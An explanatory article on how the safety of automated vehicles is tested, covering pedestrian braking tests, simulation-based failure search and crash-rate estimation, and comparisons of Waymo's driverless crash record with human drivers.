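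One possible explanation is that reflective material sends the headlights' beam straight back to the camera. The image then shows a few very bright patches on an otherwise dark body, and software trained mainly on ordinary clothes may not recognise the pattern as a person. The tests do not establish the cause, but they show that a person who is easier for a human to see is not necessarily easier for the software to detect.

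Darkness also appears to remain a problem on real roads. According to IIHS, pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads.

### Euro NCAP's child behind parked cars

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, tests how cars respond to a child who is initially hidden from view, both by day and at night. Under its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy comes out from behind two parked vehicles on the near side of the road. The smaller vehicle is closer to the dummy's path, with the larger one behind it. The dummy moves at 5 km/h, a walking pace, although the protocol describes the child as running.

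The car approaches at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. At each speed, testers can time the dummy so that it would meet the car a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way across the car's width. This gives 18 combinations by day and another 18 at night. For each, the manufacturer predicts how well the car will do, from avoiding the child dummy completely to hitting it at close to full speed. The laboratory then checks up to five of the 18 at random, leaving out any for which the manufacturer predicted the worst result.

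Random checks make it risky for a manufacturer to exaggerate, because a failed check lowers the score for the whole scenario. But one wrong prediction among the 18 has only about a 28% chance of being checked. The rules on repeating a run also favour the manufacturer. If a car does worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. A car that fails 20% of the time in some combination would pass the check about 93% of the time, instead of 80%.

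The protocol also includes "robustness layers", small changes meant to show whether a car copes with more than the standard test. The dummy may move up to 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start closer to the car's path or cross at an angle. For each scenario, the laboratory randomly picks one of the changes the manufacturer claims the car can handle.

Rain, fog, sun glare and unusual clothing are also on the list of changes, but the laboratory does not test them. Euro NCAP relies on data that manufacturers collect from real driving. The track must be dry, visibility must exceed a kilometre, and the car may not drive towards or away from direct sunlight. Euro NCAP also relies on manufacturers' data for headlight glare, darkness below the normal test level and different arrangements of parked vehicles, although it can ask for a track test of these.

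A manufacturer loses few points by ignoring these conditions. The obstructed-child scenario is worth 2.5 of the 60 points in this part of the rating, and all its robustness layers together are worth 0.25, so poor detection of a child in the rain would hardly affect the result.

### The American braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA, the US federal road safety regulator, adopted a rule that, unlike a rating, can keep a car off the market. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the systems must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

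Six months later, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in how the original rule described the test in which something hides the pedestrian. Most manufacturers have until September 1, 2029 to comply, so cars on sale in 2026 do not yet have to meet the standard. In April 2026, Nelson Mullins discussed a possible two-year extension of that deadline.

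### What these tests show about self-driving cars

All these track tests measure driver assistance, so they do not show how well an ADS would perform. Automatic emergency braking is a last resort when the driver fails to react, and its designers may delay braking to avoid false alarms. An ADS has to control the car throughout the approach. Robotaxis such as Waymo's also carry lidar and many more sensors than the cars in these tests, which should help in the dark, but tests of a Camry do not show how much.

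In this test, an ADS would also get no credit for slowing early beside parked vehicles, because testers hold the car at a set speed until its safety system reacts. They could instead give the car a destination, let it choose its own speed and release the dummy when the car reaches a certain point. They would then need to record the car's approach speed as well as whether it stopped.

### Tuning for the test, and the small number of runs

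If a published test always uses a dummy with the same height, clothes and walking speed, engineers can adjust the software until the car stops for that dummy, without making it much better at detecting real children. They can also practise with the same equipment. *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target* (Youd, 2026) reports that a commercial supplier can now provide a new child dummy for official tests.

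Euro NCAP representative van Ratingen says in CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real-world testing* that testers need to move away from "single point optimisations", in which a car does well at exactly the speeds and positions on the test list. The random checks and robustness layers are a step in this direction, but they vary the dummy's movement much more than its appearance. The tests with reflective clothing show that a change of appearance alone can turn some successes into complete failure.

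A secret and more varied set of tests would make tuning harder, but it would not solve the problem of having too few runs. The Camry avoided the dummy in all five of its night runs in ordinary clothes, which at 95% confidence rules out only failure rates above about 45%. The true rate is probably much lower, since the car also passed its daytime runs and braked at similar distances each time, but five runs are too few to tell whether it fails once in 50 attempts or once in 5,000.

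By the rule from the mileage calculations, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At ten minutes per run, this would take 500 hours on the track for a single combination of car, speed, dummy and clothing.

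## Simulation and the automated search for failures

At ten seconds per run, one computer could simulate those 3,000 runs in a little over eight hours, compared with 500 hours on a track. Engineers use simulation to find failures so they can correct them, and to estimate how often the car would fail on the road. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

A method can be good for finding failures and useless for estimating how often they happen, or the reverse. If a program makes the car crash in 500 of 1,000 runs, engineers have plenty of failures to study, but they can't conclude that the car crashes half the time, because the program set up the runs to cause crashes. Engineers also can't tell what to repair just from an accurate estimate of one crash per million trips.

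### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding failures. Researchers first developed it for software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and later applied it to cars. An adversary, which is a program that controls the car's surroundings, looks for the most likely way to make the car crash. For the child stepping out after dark, the search could work like this:

1. Every tenth of a second, the adversary picks a disturbance. It can change the child's speed or direction, or add an error to the sensor data.
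2. The simulator moves everything forward by a tenth of a second, and the car's software responds.
3. The adversary receives a score equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, according to a model of how people and sensors normally behave. These logarithms are negative, so a common disturbance costs the adversary little and a rare one costs it a lot.
4. If the run ends in a collision, the adversary receives a large bonus. If not, it receives a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the car and the child, so near misses score better than wide ones.
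5. A learning algorithm uses the scores to pick better disturbances, and the process repeats for thousands of runs.

Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process, in which each new state depends only on the current state and the choice made there.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total score for a crash is the bonus plus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose the child stops and then suddenly runs, which has a probability of 1 in 100, and the camera misses her in three pictures in a row, with a probability of 1 in 10 for each. The sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and its logarithm is −11.5. In another crash, the camera works perfectly but the child sprints at 9 m/s. The model gives this a probability of 1 in 100 million, whose logarithm is −18.4, so the search favours the first crash.

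The search returns the most likely crash it has found, but it may have missed a likelier one. The probability of the returned crash is also not the car's failure rate. If that crash had a probability of 1 in 100,000, a million other crash sequences with a probability of 1 in 10 billion each would together be ten times as likely, although none would look important on its own.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

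An adversary without the likelihood score gets the same reward for every crash, so it learns to cause whichever crash is easiest. It may make a pedestrian run at 15 m/s, faster than any human has ever run, or make a vehicle in the next lane swerve into the car with a tenth of a second's warning. Engineers learn almost nothing about the car's software from either crash.

The likelihood score steers the search away from improbable crashes but does not remove unavoidable ones. A drunk driver who crosses the centre line just ahead is a realistic danger, but the car may have no time to get out of the way. Testers therefore have to check separately whether the car could have escaped, to avoid what Li and colleagues call false rejection.

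Liu and colleagues did this for vehicles cutting in by calculating the gentlest braking that would prevent a collision. They excluded any case that required harder braking than human drivers had managed in recorded cut-ins. They tested Autoware, an open-source ADS, on 14 types of scenario in simulation, running each case three times. Autoware never hit a pedestrian in the 50 cases at a marked crossing, but it hit one at least once in 26 of the 33 cases away from a crossing. In one of those 26, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which gave the car ample room. Autoware braked late and never harder than 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of what good brakes can do on a dry road.

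### Bayesian optimisation

Detailed simulations can be too slow to run thousands of times. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of runs needed by using earlier results to choose each new one. Engineers define a score for how dangerous a run is and simulate a few concrete scenarios spread across the logical scenario. They fit a statistical model to the results, which predicts the score for every untested combination of parameters and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They next simulate a combination for which the predicted danger or the uncertainty is high, update the model with the result, and repeat the process.

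Awasthi and colleagues tried this on planning software they had written for overtaking on a two-lane highway. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. A full grid of 1,331 runs included 56 in which the car left the road and 52 in which the software could not compute a plan. Bayesian optimisation found an example of each failure in fewer than 100 runs on average when it used the better of two rules for choosing the next run. The other rule tended to keep returning to the first failure it found, and 7 of its 20 searches did not find both types within the 150-run limit.

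The full grid is a weak baseline, though. Each failure made up about 4% of the grid, so random sampling would find both in fewer than 40 runs on average. The result shows that engineers don't need to run the whole grid, but not that this search is faster than random sampling. The search should have a larger advantage when failures are much rarer, as long as the danger score rises gradually as the car gets closer to failing.

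### Scenarios written by language models

Bayesian optimisation can vary only the parameters that engineers have listed, whereas a language model can generate cases outside that list, such as a child in a costume or a man carrying a mirror.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* describes a system from the University of York that runs on a laptop and is meant for autonomous machines in general. One language model reads the safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and its surroundings, then writes a scenario in a structured format. A separate language model criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. After a simulated run, the system either varies a scenario that exposed a problem or generates a new one. According to the paper, the system found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods did.

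Zhou and colleagues warn that a generated scenario can make sense as text but contain movements that no vehicle could make. They also found no standard measures of the quality of generated scenarios. Simulation can catch some impossible movements, and the second language model can reject some implausible stories. Neither shows how often a scenario occurs on real roads, so the method can help find failures but not estimate their rate.

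### How many random runs an estimate needs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road, and count the failures. If the car fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and this count typically varies by √(np) either way. The relative error is therefore 1/√(np). To bring it down to 10%, testers need about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs when p is one in a million.

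At ten seconds per run, one computer would need about 32 years. Even then, the estimate would be within 10% of the true rate only about two-thirds of the time. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 384 million runs. So the curse of rarity also applies to simulated driving. Testers need a way to make failures more frequent while still being able to estimate their real probability.

### Importance sampling

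In importance sampling, testers deliberately simulate dangerous situations too often, then give each failure less weight to make up for it. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the scenario in run i, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P/q is the weight. If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a failure in it counts as only a thousandth of a failure.

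Suppose a child steps out on 1 of every 1,000 trips past a row of parked vehicles, and the street lamp there is broken on 1 of every 100, independently of the child. The car hits the child 10% of the time when both happen, and never otherwise. Its true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million. In the simulation, testers make each of the two events happen half the time:

| Situation | Probability on the road | Probability in the test | Weight |
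|---|---|---|---|
| Child steps out, lamp broken | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.00004 |
| Child steps out, lamp working | 0.00099 | 0.25 | 0.00396 |
| No child, lamp broken | 0.00999 | 0.25 | 0.03996 |
| No child, lamp working | 0.98901 | 0.25 | 3.95604 |

In 1,000 runs, both events happen about 250 times and the car hits the child about 25 times. Each collision has a weight of 0.00004, so the estimate is 25 × 0.00004 / 1,000, or one in a million. The relative error is about 20%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 3,900 runs, compared with 100 million for random sampling.

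The weights can also make an estimate unstable. Suppose the car also hits the child once in every 10,000 times she steps out under a working lamp, which raises the true collision rate by about 10%. A test of 1,000 runs has a 2.5% chance of including such a collision. If none occurs, the estimate will typically be about 9% too low. If one does, it counts as much as 99 of the other collisions and makes the estimate more than four times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true rate, but a single test can still be far off.

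The estimate is unbiased only if the test gives some probability to every situation in which the car can fail. If the testers had broken the lamp in every run, they would never have found the collisions that happen when it works. Ideally, a test would consist entirely of failures, sampled in proportion to their real probabilities, and every weight would then equal p. But to design that test, the testers would already have to know all the failures.

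### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate how often structures fail, calculates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate.

To estimate how often the car would hit the child, testers could begin with 1,000 random runs and rank them by how close the car came to her. Suppose the closest 100 all came within 3 metres. The computer makes small random changes to those 100 scenarios and rejects any change that takes the distance above 3 metres. It also applies a rule that keeps the scenarios in proportion to their real probabilities. When it has 1,000 scenarios within 3 metres, it uses the closest 100 to set a new limit, perhaps 1.5 metres, and repeats the process. If the car hits the child in a tenth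 of the runs at the sixth stage, the estimated collision rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

This takes about 5,500 runs, with a relative error of at least 23%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 30,000 runs or more, because many scenarios are close copies of one another and add less information than independent ones.

The method depends on near misses leading towards collisions. If the perception software fails only when the child wears a particular costume, near misses with children in other clothes do not guide the search towards that costume. At the first stage, the computer may discard the few runs that include the costume, so that the rate it later reports is for a different kind of collision.

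### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Testers can choose q by hand when only a child and a lamp matter, but not for traffic in which many vehicles each choose a manoeuvre several times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose q. Most vehicles in their simulation drive as people do in recordings. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a probability that depends on the situation.

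In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. This is difficult for driving because dangerous moments are rare, a problem known as the "curse of rarity". Dense reinforcement learning removes the harmless moments from the training data and joins up the dangerous ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives the example of another driver running a red light as a moment that would be kept.

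The researchers first used the method only to cause crashes. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car, receiving 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, while the dense version discarded 99.3% of the moments and learned to cause crashes much more often.

Estimating a crash rate required a different reward. It penalises crashes that have large weights, because a few of these can distort the estimate, as in the example with the working lamp. One way of training the network produced more and more crashes, which would have looked like an improvement to researchers who only counted crashes, but it underestimated the crash rate.

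The main experiment tested a simple driving model over 400 metres of two-lane highway. Random sampling needed about 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the trained traffic needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of runs fell by a smaller factor because those crashes had unequal weights. The estimate therefore required about 290 crashes in the trained traffic, compared with 30 under random sampling, for the same precision. At a simulated German roundabout, the method needed about 2,400 times fewer runs. Feng and colleagues report reductions of 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments.

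These savings are relative to random sampling in the same simulator. "Unbiased" in the paper means that the results agree on average with ordinary simulated traffic. If the simulated traffic is unrealistic, the trained version will produce the same wrong crash rate faster.

### TeraSim

The same research group built this technique into an open-source traffic simulator, and *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the simulator to estimate a crash rate for Autoware. Simulated road users can make specific mistakes under set conditions. For example, a driver within 20 metres of a vehicle moving at least 5 m/s slower may fail to brake. The researchers set the probabilities of these mistakes using crash data.

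In one simulation study, researchers ran about 6,000 episodes and gave Autoware's planning software the true positions of everything around it, so its perception was effectively perfect. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times their figure for human drivers. Perception errors cannot explain any of these crashes, and the system might have done worse with its own cameras and lidar.

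Liu and colleagues, from the same group, report 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles from about 3,500 episodes. Both papers report a total of 936 hours of computing, so the second figure may not be independent of the first. Liu and colleagues use a higher crash rate for human drivers, which lowers the ratio to about 1,000. They acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so neither estimate applies to robotaxis.

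The simulations also exposed specific failures in Autoware. In one, Autoware braked to a stop when a vehicle cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind hit it. Sun and colleagues point out that Autoware did not cause the crash but contributed to it by being so cautious. In another, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout after steering around a vehicle that had edged in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a test with a few fixed scenarios could easily miss the fault. Liu and colleagues reported it to Autoware's developers, who corrected it.

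### Choosing a small set of tests

A regulator with a test track can't run 91,000 tests. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, describe a way to choose about a hundred that represent both ordinary driving and its extremes. From recordings of about 33 million miles driven by American volunteers, they took 15-second segments, 55,920 of normal driving and 90 of crashes. They described each segment with 48 numbers, such as the car's lowest speed and its smallest distance from another vehicle.

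The program selected 118 segments that differ as much as possible from one another and gave each a weight so that the weighted set has nearly the same statistics as the full collection. Seventy-seven of the segments are among the most unusual 1% of the collection. A tester runs the ADS through all 118 and estimates its crash rate relative to human drivers from the weights of the segments it fails.

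The weights matter more than the number of failures. In two made-up examples, an ADS fails five of the 118 tests. Its estimated crash rate is far below the human rate if those five situations are rare, but almost 14 times the human rate if they are common. The team also checked the method on the volunteers, for whom the ratio to the human rate should be 1. The estimate was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 3.14). This is consistent with 1, but the interval is so wide that the method could not distinguish a system twice as safe as people from one twice as dangerous.

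The 118 segments together last less than half an hour. A car that fails once in every 1,000 attempts at some common manoeuvre will probably pass every test, giving it an estimated crash rate of zero. None of the 48 numbers describes lighting, weather or pedestrians, so the method could select a varied set of tests that doesn't include a child in the dark.

Such a set may still be useful for comparing systems. Feng Guo, one of the researchers, says in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* that companies choose safe surroundings for their first launches, which makes early crash records hard to compare with those of ordinary drivers. Testing every system in the same situations would avoid this problem.

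### From the simulator to the road

A failure rate measured in simulation applies to the road only if the simulator is roughly accurate about what the sensors detect, how people behave and how often each situation occurs.

Sensors are hardest to simulate accurately in the conditions that matter most for edge cases. To test whether a camera can detect a child at night, the simulator has to reproduce headlights reflecting off a wet road, light scattering in the windscreen and motion blur as the child moves. If it leaves these out, the software may detect the child easily in every run. The software can also fail on artificial images for reasons that do not exist on the road, such as the texture of a computer-drawn jacket.

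Engineers can avoid rendering camera images by giving the planning software a list of objects with random errors added, as TeraSim does. But if a dark jacket makes a real camera miss a child in frame after frame, and the simulator generates each miss independently, the simulated car will have the right error rate per frame but a collision rate that is much too low.

Simulated people also have to respond realistically to the car. A pedestrian in a recording cannot react when the software brakes earlier than the original driver did. Simulators therefore use models of human behaviour, but Sun and colleagues note that traditional models follow fixed rules that are too simple to capture how people interact. Models that learn from recordings are more realistic, but most cover only a few seconds or one area. Even an excellent model of how pedestrians treat human drivers may not predict how they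 treat a car with nobody in it.

Errors in the assumed probabilities cause errors in the estimate. In the importance-sampling example, if testers assume that children step out on 1 in 1,000 trips but the real rate is 1 in 500, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. A billion more runs would not correct this, but they would narrow the error bars and make the wrong estimate look more certain. Testers can repeat the calculation with different assumptions to see how much the result changes, but they need road data to decide which assumption is right.

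These errors matter less for finding failures, because engineers can investigate each failure and discard those that the simulator caused. The York paper cites research in which even a crude simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. Engineers cannot check an estimate in the same way, because they cannot inspect failures that an unrealistic simulator never produced.

### How engineers check a simulator

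One check is to compare simulated traffic with official records. Liu and colleagues found that the human drivers in their simulator had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The mix of crash types and locations was also similar to Ann Arbor's. The test is demanding because even small errors in simulated behaviour could change the crash rate greatly. But they used crash data to set how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, which may explain some of the agreement. They also had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulator's.

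The comparison also covers only human drivers. Engineers can check the simulated ADS by repeating some of its runs on a track, but agreement on a dry track is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate in rain.

Another approach combines simulation with a track test. Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware on empty test tracks in Michigan while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. The test included the car's real steering, brakes and delays, and nobody was in danger. However, lidar cannot detect a virtual vehicle, so the computer has to tell Autoware where each one is, which makes the set-up a better test of control than of perception.

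### Generative world models

Generative world models could make simulated sensor data more realistic. These neural networks learn from recorded driving and produce new sensor data, usually video, showing what would happen next. GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2023, generates driving video from existing video, written descriptions and the car's actions. A tester could ask for the same street in rain or with a child on the pavement without building either scene by hand.

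Newer models produce more than video. According to Zhou and colleagues, UMGen (2025) generates the car's movement, the map and the surrounding traffic together, and Genesis (2025) generates camera video and matching lidar data. The video and lidar data must match because an ADS compares data from its sensors. If a child appears in the video but not in the lidar data, the test could trigger a failure that would not happen on the road. Zhou and colleagues call the early results promising but say broader validation is still under way.

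A world model can produce scenes that look realistic but in which road users behave unrealistically. Sun and colleagues report that such models often get the interactions between road users wrong and produce movements that break the laws of physics, and that these errors become more common as a simulation gets longer. This limits the models to short scenarios. For example, a simulated child might pass through the corner of a van or speed up faster than any person could, and a resulting collision would be caused by an error in the world model, not in the car's driving.

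World models also make importance sampling harder to apply. The weights require the probability of each scenario on the road, which a realistic video does not provide. Some models can calculate how likely a scene is given their training data, but if that data contains almost no scenes of children running out at night, the calculated probability of such scenes will be unreliable. Testers can already use generated scenes to find failures, but to estimate a crash rate from them, they would still need to measure how often such scenes occur in real traffic.

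## The crash record of driverless fleets

Crashes on real streets provide evidence that doesn't depend on how well anyone has modelled sensors or pedestrians. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, which is enough to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. The result depends on how researchers count crashes for each group, and it is much more informative about ordinary driving than about edge cases.

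### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025, it covered almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, cites a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures somebody or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing reported crashes per mile would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

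To avoid this, researchers choose outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward by 47%, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, which means that about 100 crashes happen for every 68 the police record.

The human drivers in the comparison must also drive in the same places. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would suit neither city. The company uses crash and mileage records from the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

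Researchers can also confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so its crash rate should be compared with crashed vehicles per mile for human drivers. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile instead would make the fleet look almost twice as bad.

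The federal rule does not require companies to report their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough of it to calculate a crash rate for a large driverless fleet.

### Waymo's own figures

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that injuries in single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

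Waymo applies the same methods on its safety hub, a web page that it updates as new federal crash data come out. The hub reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out at 3 crashes where people would have had about 58. The figures to June 2026 include:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
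|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The hub shows its intervals only as bars on a chart. The intervals in the table come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for small counts, which treats the human crash rate as known. They understate the uncertainty because the human rate is an estimate. For example, without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

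The serious-injury count is also so small that three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time.

The benchmark also changes between updates. In the Waymo edition that ran to March 2026, the human injury rate for San Francisco was 7.25 per million miles instead of 6.71. The number of serious crashes was 3 in both editions, although the fleet drove about 51 million miles between them.

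### An outside count

Teoh and colleagues avoided having to estimate how many crashes people fail to report. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if somebody complained of pain but left the scene.

One analysis began with 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded those that happened on private property, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. It classed 159 of these, or 22%, as ones a reasonable person would or might have reported. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles.

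A study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirmed the company's earlier analyses.

It does so for crashes overall, but has too few cases to confirm the figures for pedestrians and cyclists. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four. The interval runs from 97% fewer such crashes to 69% more. Three of the 64 involved a cyclist, slightly more than the 2.5 expected from human drivers, but that difference could easily be chance. The results also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, since they classed 33 of the 39 crashes in which any company's vehicle touched a pedestrian as too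 minor to report.

The two analyses differ most over San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo's hub reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measure different outcomes and also use different human benchmarks. IIHS's rate for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the 6.71 that Waymo uses. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives extra weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

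Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the conditions its cars face, but the size of the adjustment makes the exact percentage in San Francisco less certain. Even compared with IIHS's human rate, which is much lower than that benchmark, Waymo has about half as many injury crashes there, at 0.67 per million miles.

The IIHS study is independent of Waymo's analysis, but its mileage and crash descriptions come from the company. Jang's paper gives a reason to be careful with such descriptions. He had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the damage recorded elsewhere in the federal form showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model agreed in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way operators word their accounts. Human readers may be less easily misled, but they were reading the same kind of text.

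### Other operators

Jang estimates how likely a crash is to be of a given type once it has happened. This doesn't require mileage, so he could include every company that reports to NHTSA. He collected 2,450 incidents up to August 2026, but could compare only the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with crashes of human-driven cars, because the national sample of police-reported crashes ends in 2024.

Two differences between driverless and human crashes held under every definition of a crash serious enough to count. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a share of driverless crashes 0.23 to 0.46 times as large as their share of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, hitting and being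 hit are equally common by definition.

These results compare the shares of different crash types, not crash rates. If a company halved its single-vehicle crashes but doubled all its others, its share of single-vehicle crashes would fall sharply even though its cars had become more dangerous. The results also depend heavily on Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents in the comparison. When Waymo is excluded, the rear-end result has the same direction but becomes very uncertain.

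Jang also found that companies fill in the federal form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading sign of how serious a crash was, because companies often tow a robotaxi that has hardly any damage but cannot resume driving by itself.

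Evidence on Cruise's crash rate is limited. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco, using about one million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Cruise had the higher crash rate, though these figures include minor contacts and cover a short period. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, almost all in 2023, the year the company stopped driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of the 41, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo.

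Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the same data, none of them recorded as driverless. Without mileage figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether that number is high. Waymo's results therefore cannot support a claim about robotaxis in general.

### Fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any of these companies' automated vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles are less deadly than human drivers, because at the human rate for the same areas and types of road, their 50 million miles would have included about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

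Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. It counts deaths in the category of serious injury or worse, so at most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. The fleet has now driven almost the 275 million miles that a test without a single death would require, but it used many versions of the software, and the 275 million figure is based on a national death rate that includes freeways.

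### Objections and replies

Waymo analyses its own safety, which is the most obvious objection to its results. The company says that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the crash list, mileage and benchmark data to repeat the calculation. Insurance claims offer another check, because claimants have a strong incentive to report their losses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with nine claims for property damage and two for injury. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers, and 86% and 90% lower than those for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo also took part in this study, alongside the insurer Swiss Re.

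Empty cars complicate comparisons of injury rates. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody on board. Jang's crash-type study found that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure somebody. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The IIHS data support this reply, since crashes of all severities fell by 68%, and having nobody on board doesn't prevent a collision.

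Waymo's crash figures come from a limited operational design domain, surface streets in five areas with little snow, so they don't cover freeways or winter roads. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same counties, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how the cars would perform in other conditions.

Software updates raise a similar difficulty. Waymo combines all versions because dividing the miles between them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. In his insurance paper, Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. He also calculated that, even with 116 million miles in the data, an insurer estimating a city's crash rate should give only 12% to 46% of the weight to that city's own record and the rest to the average for all cities.

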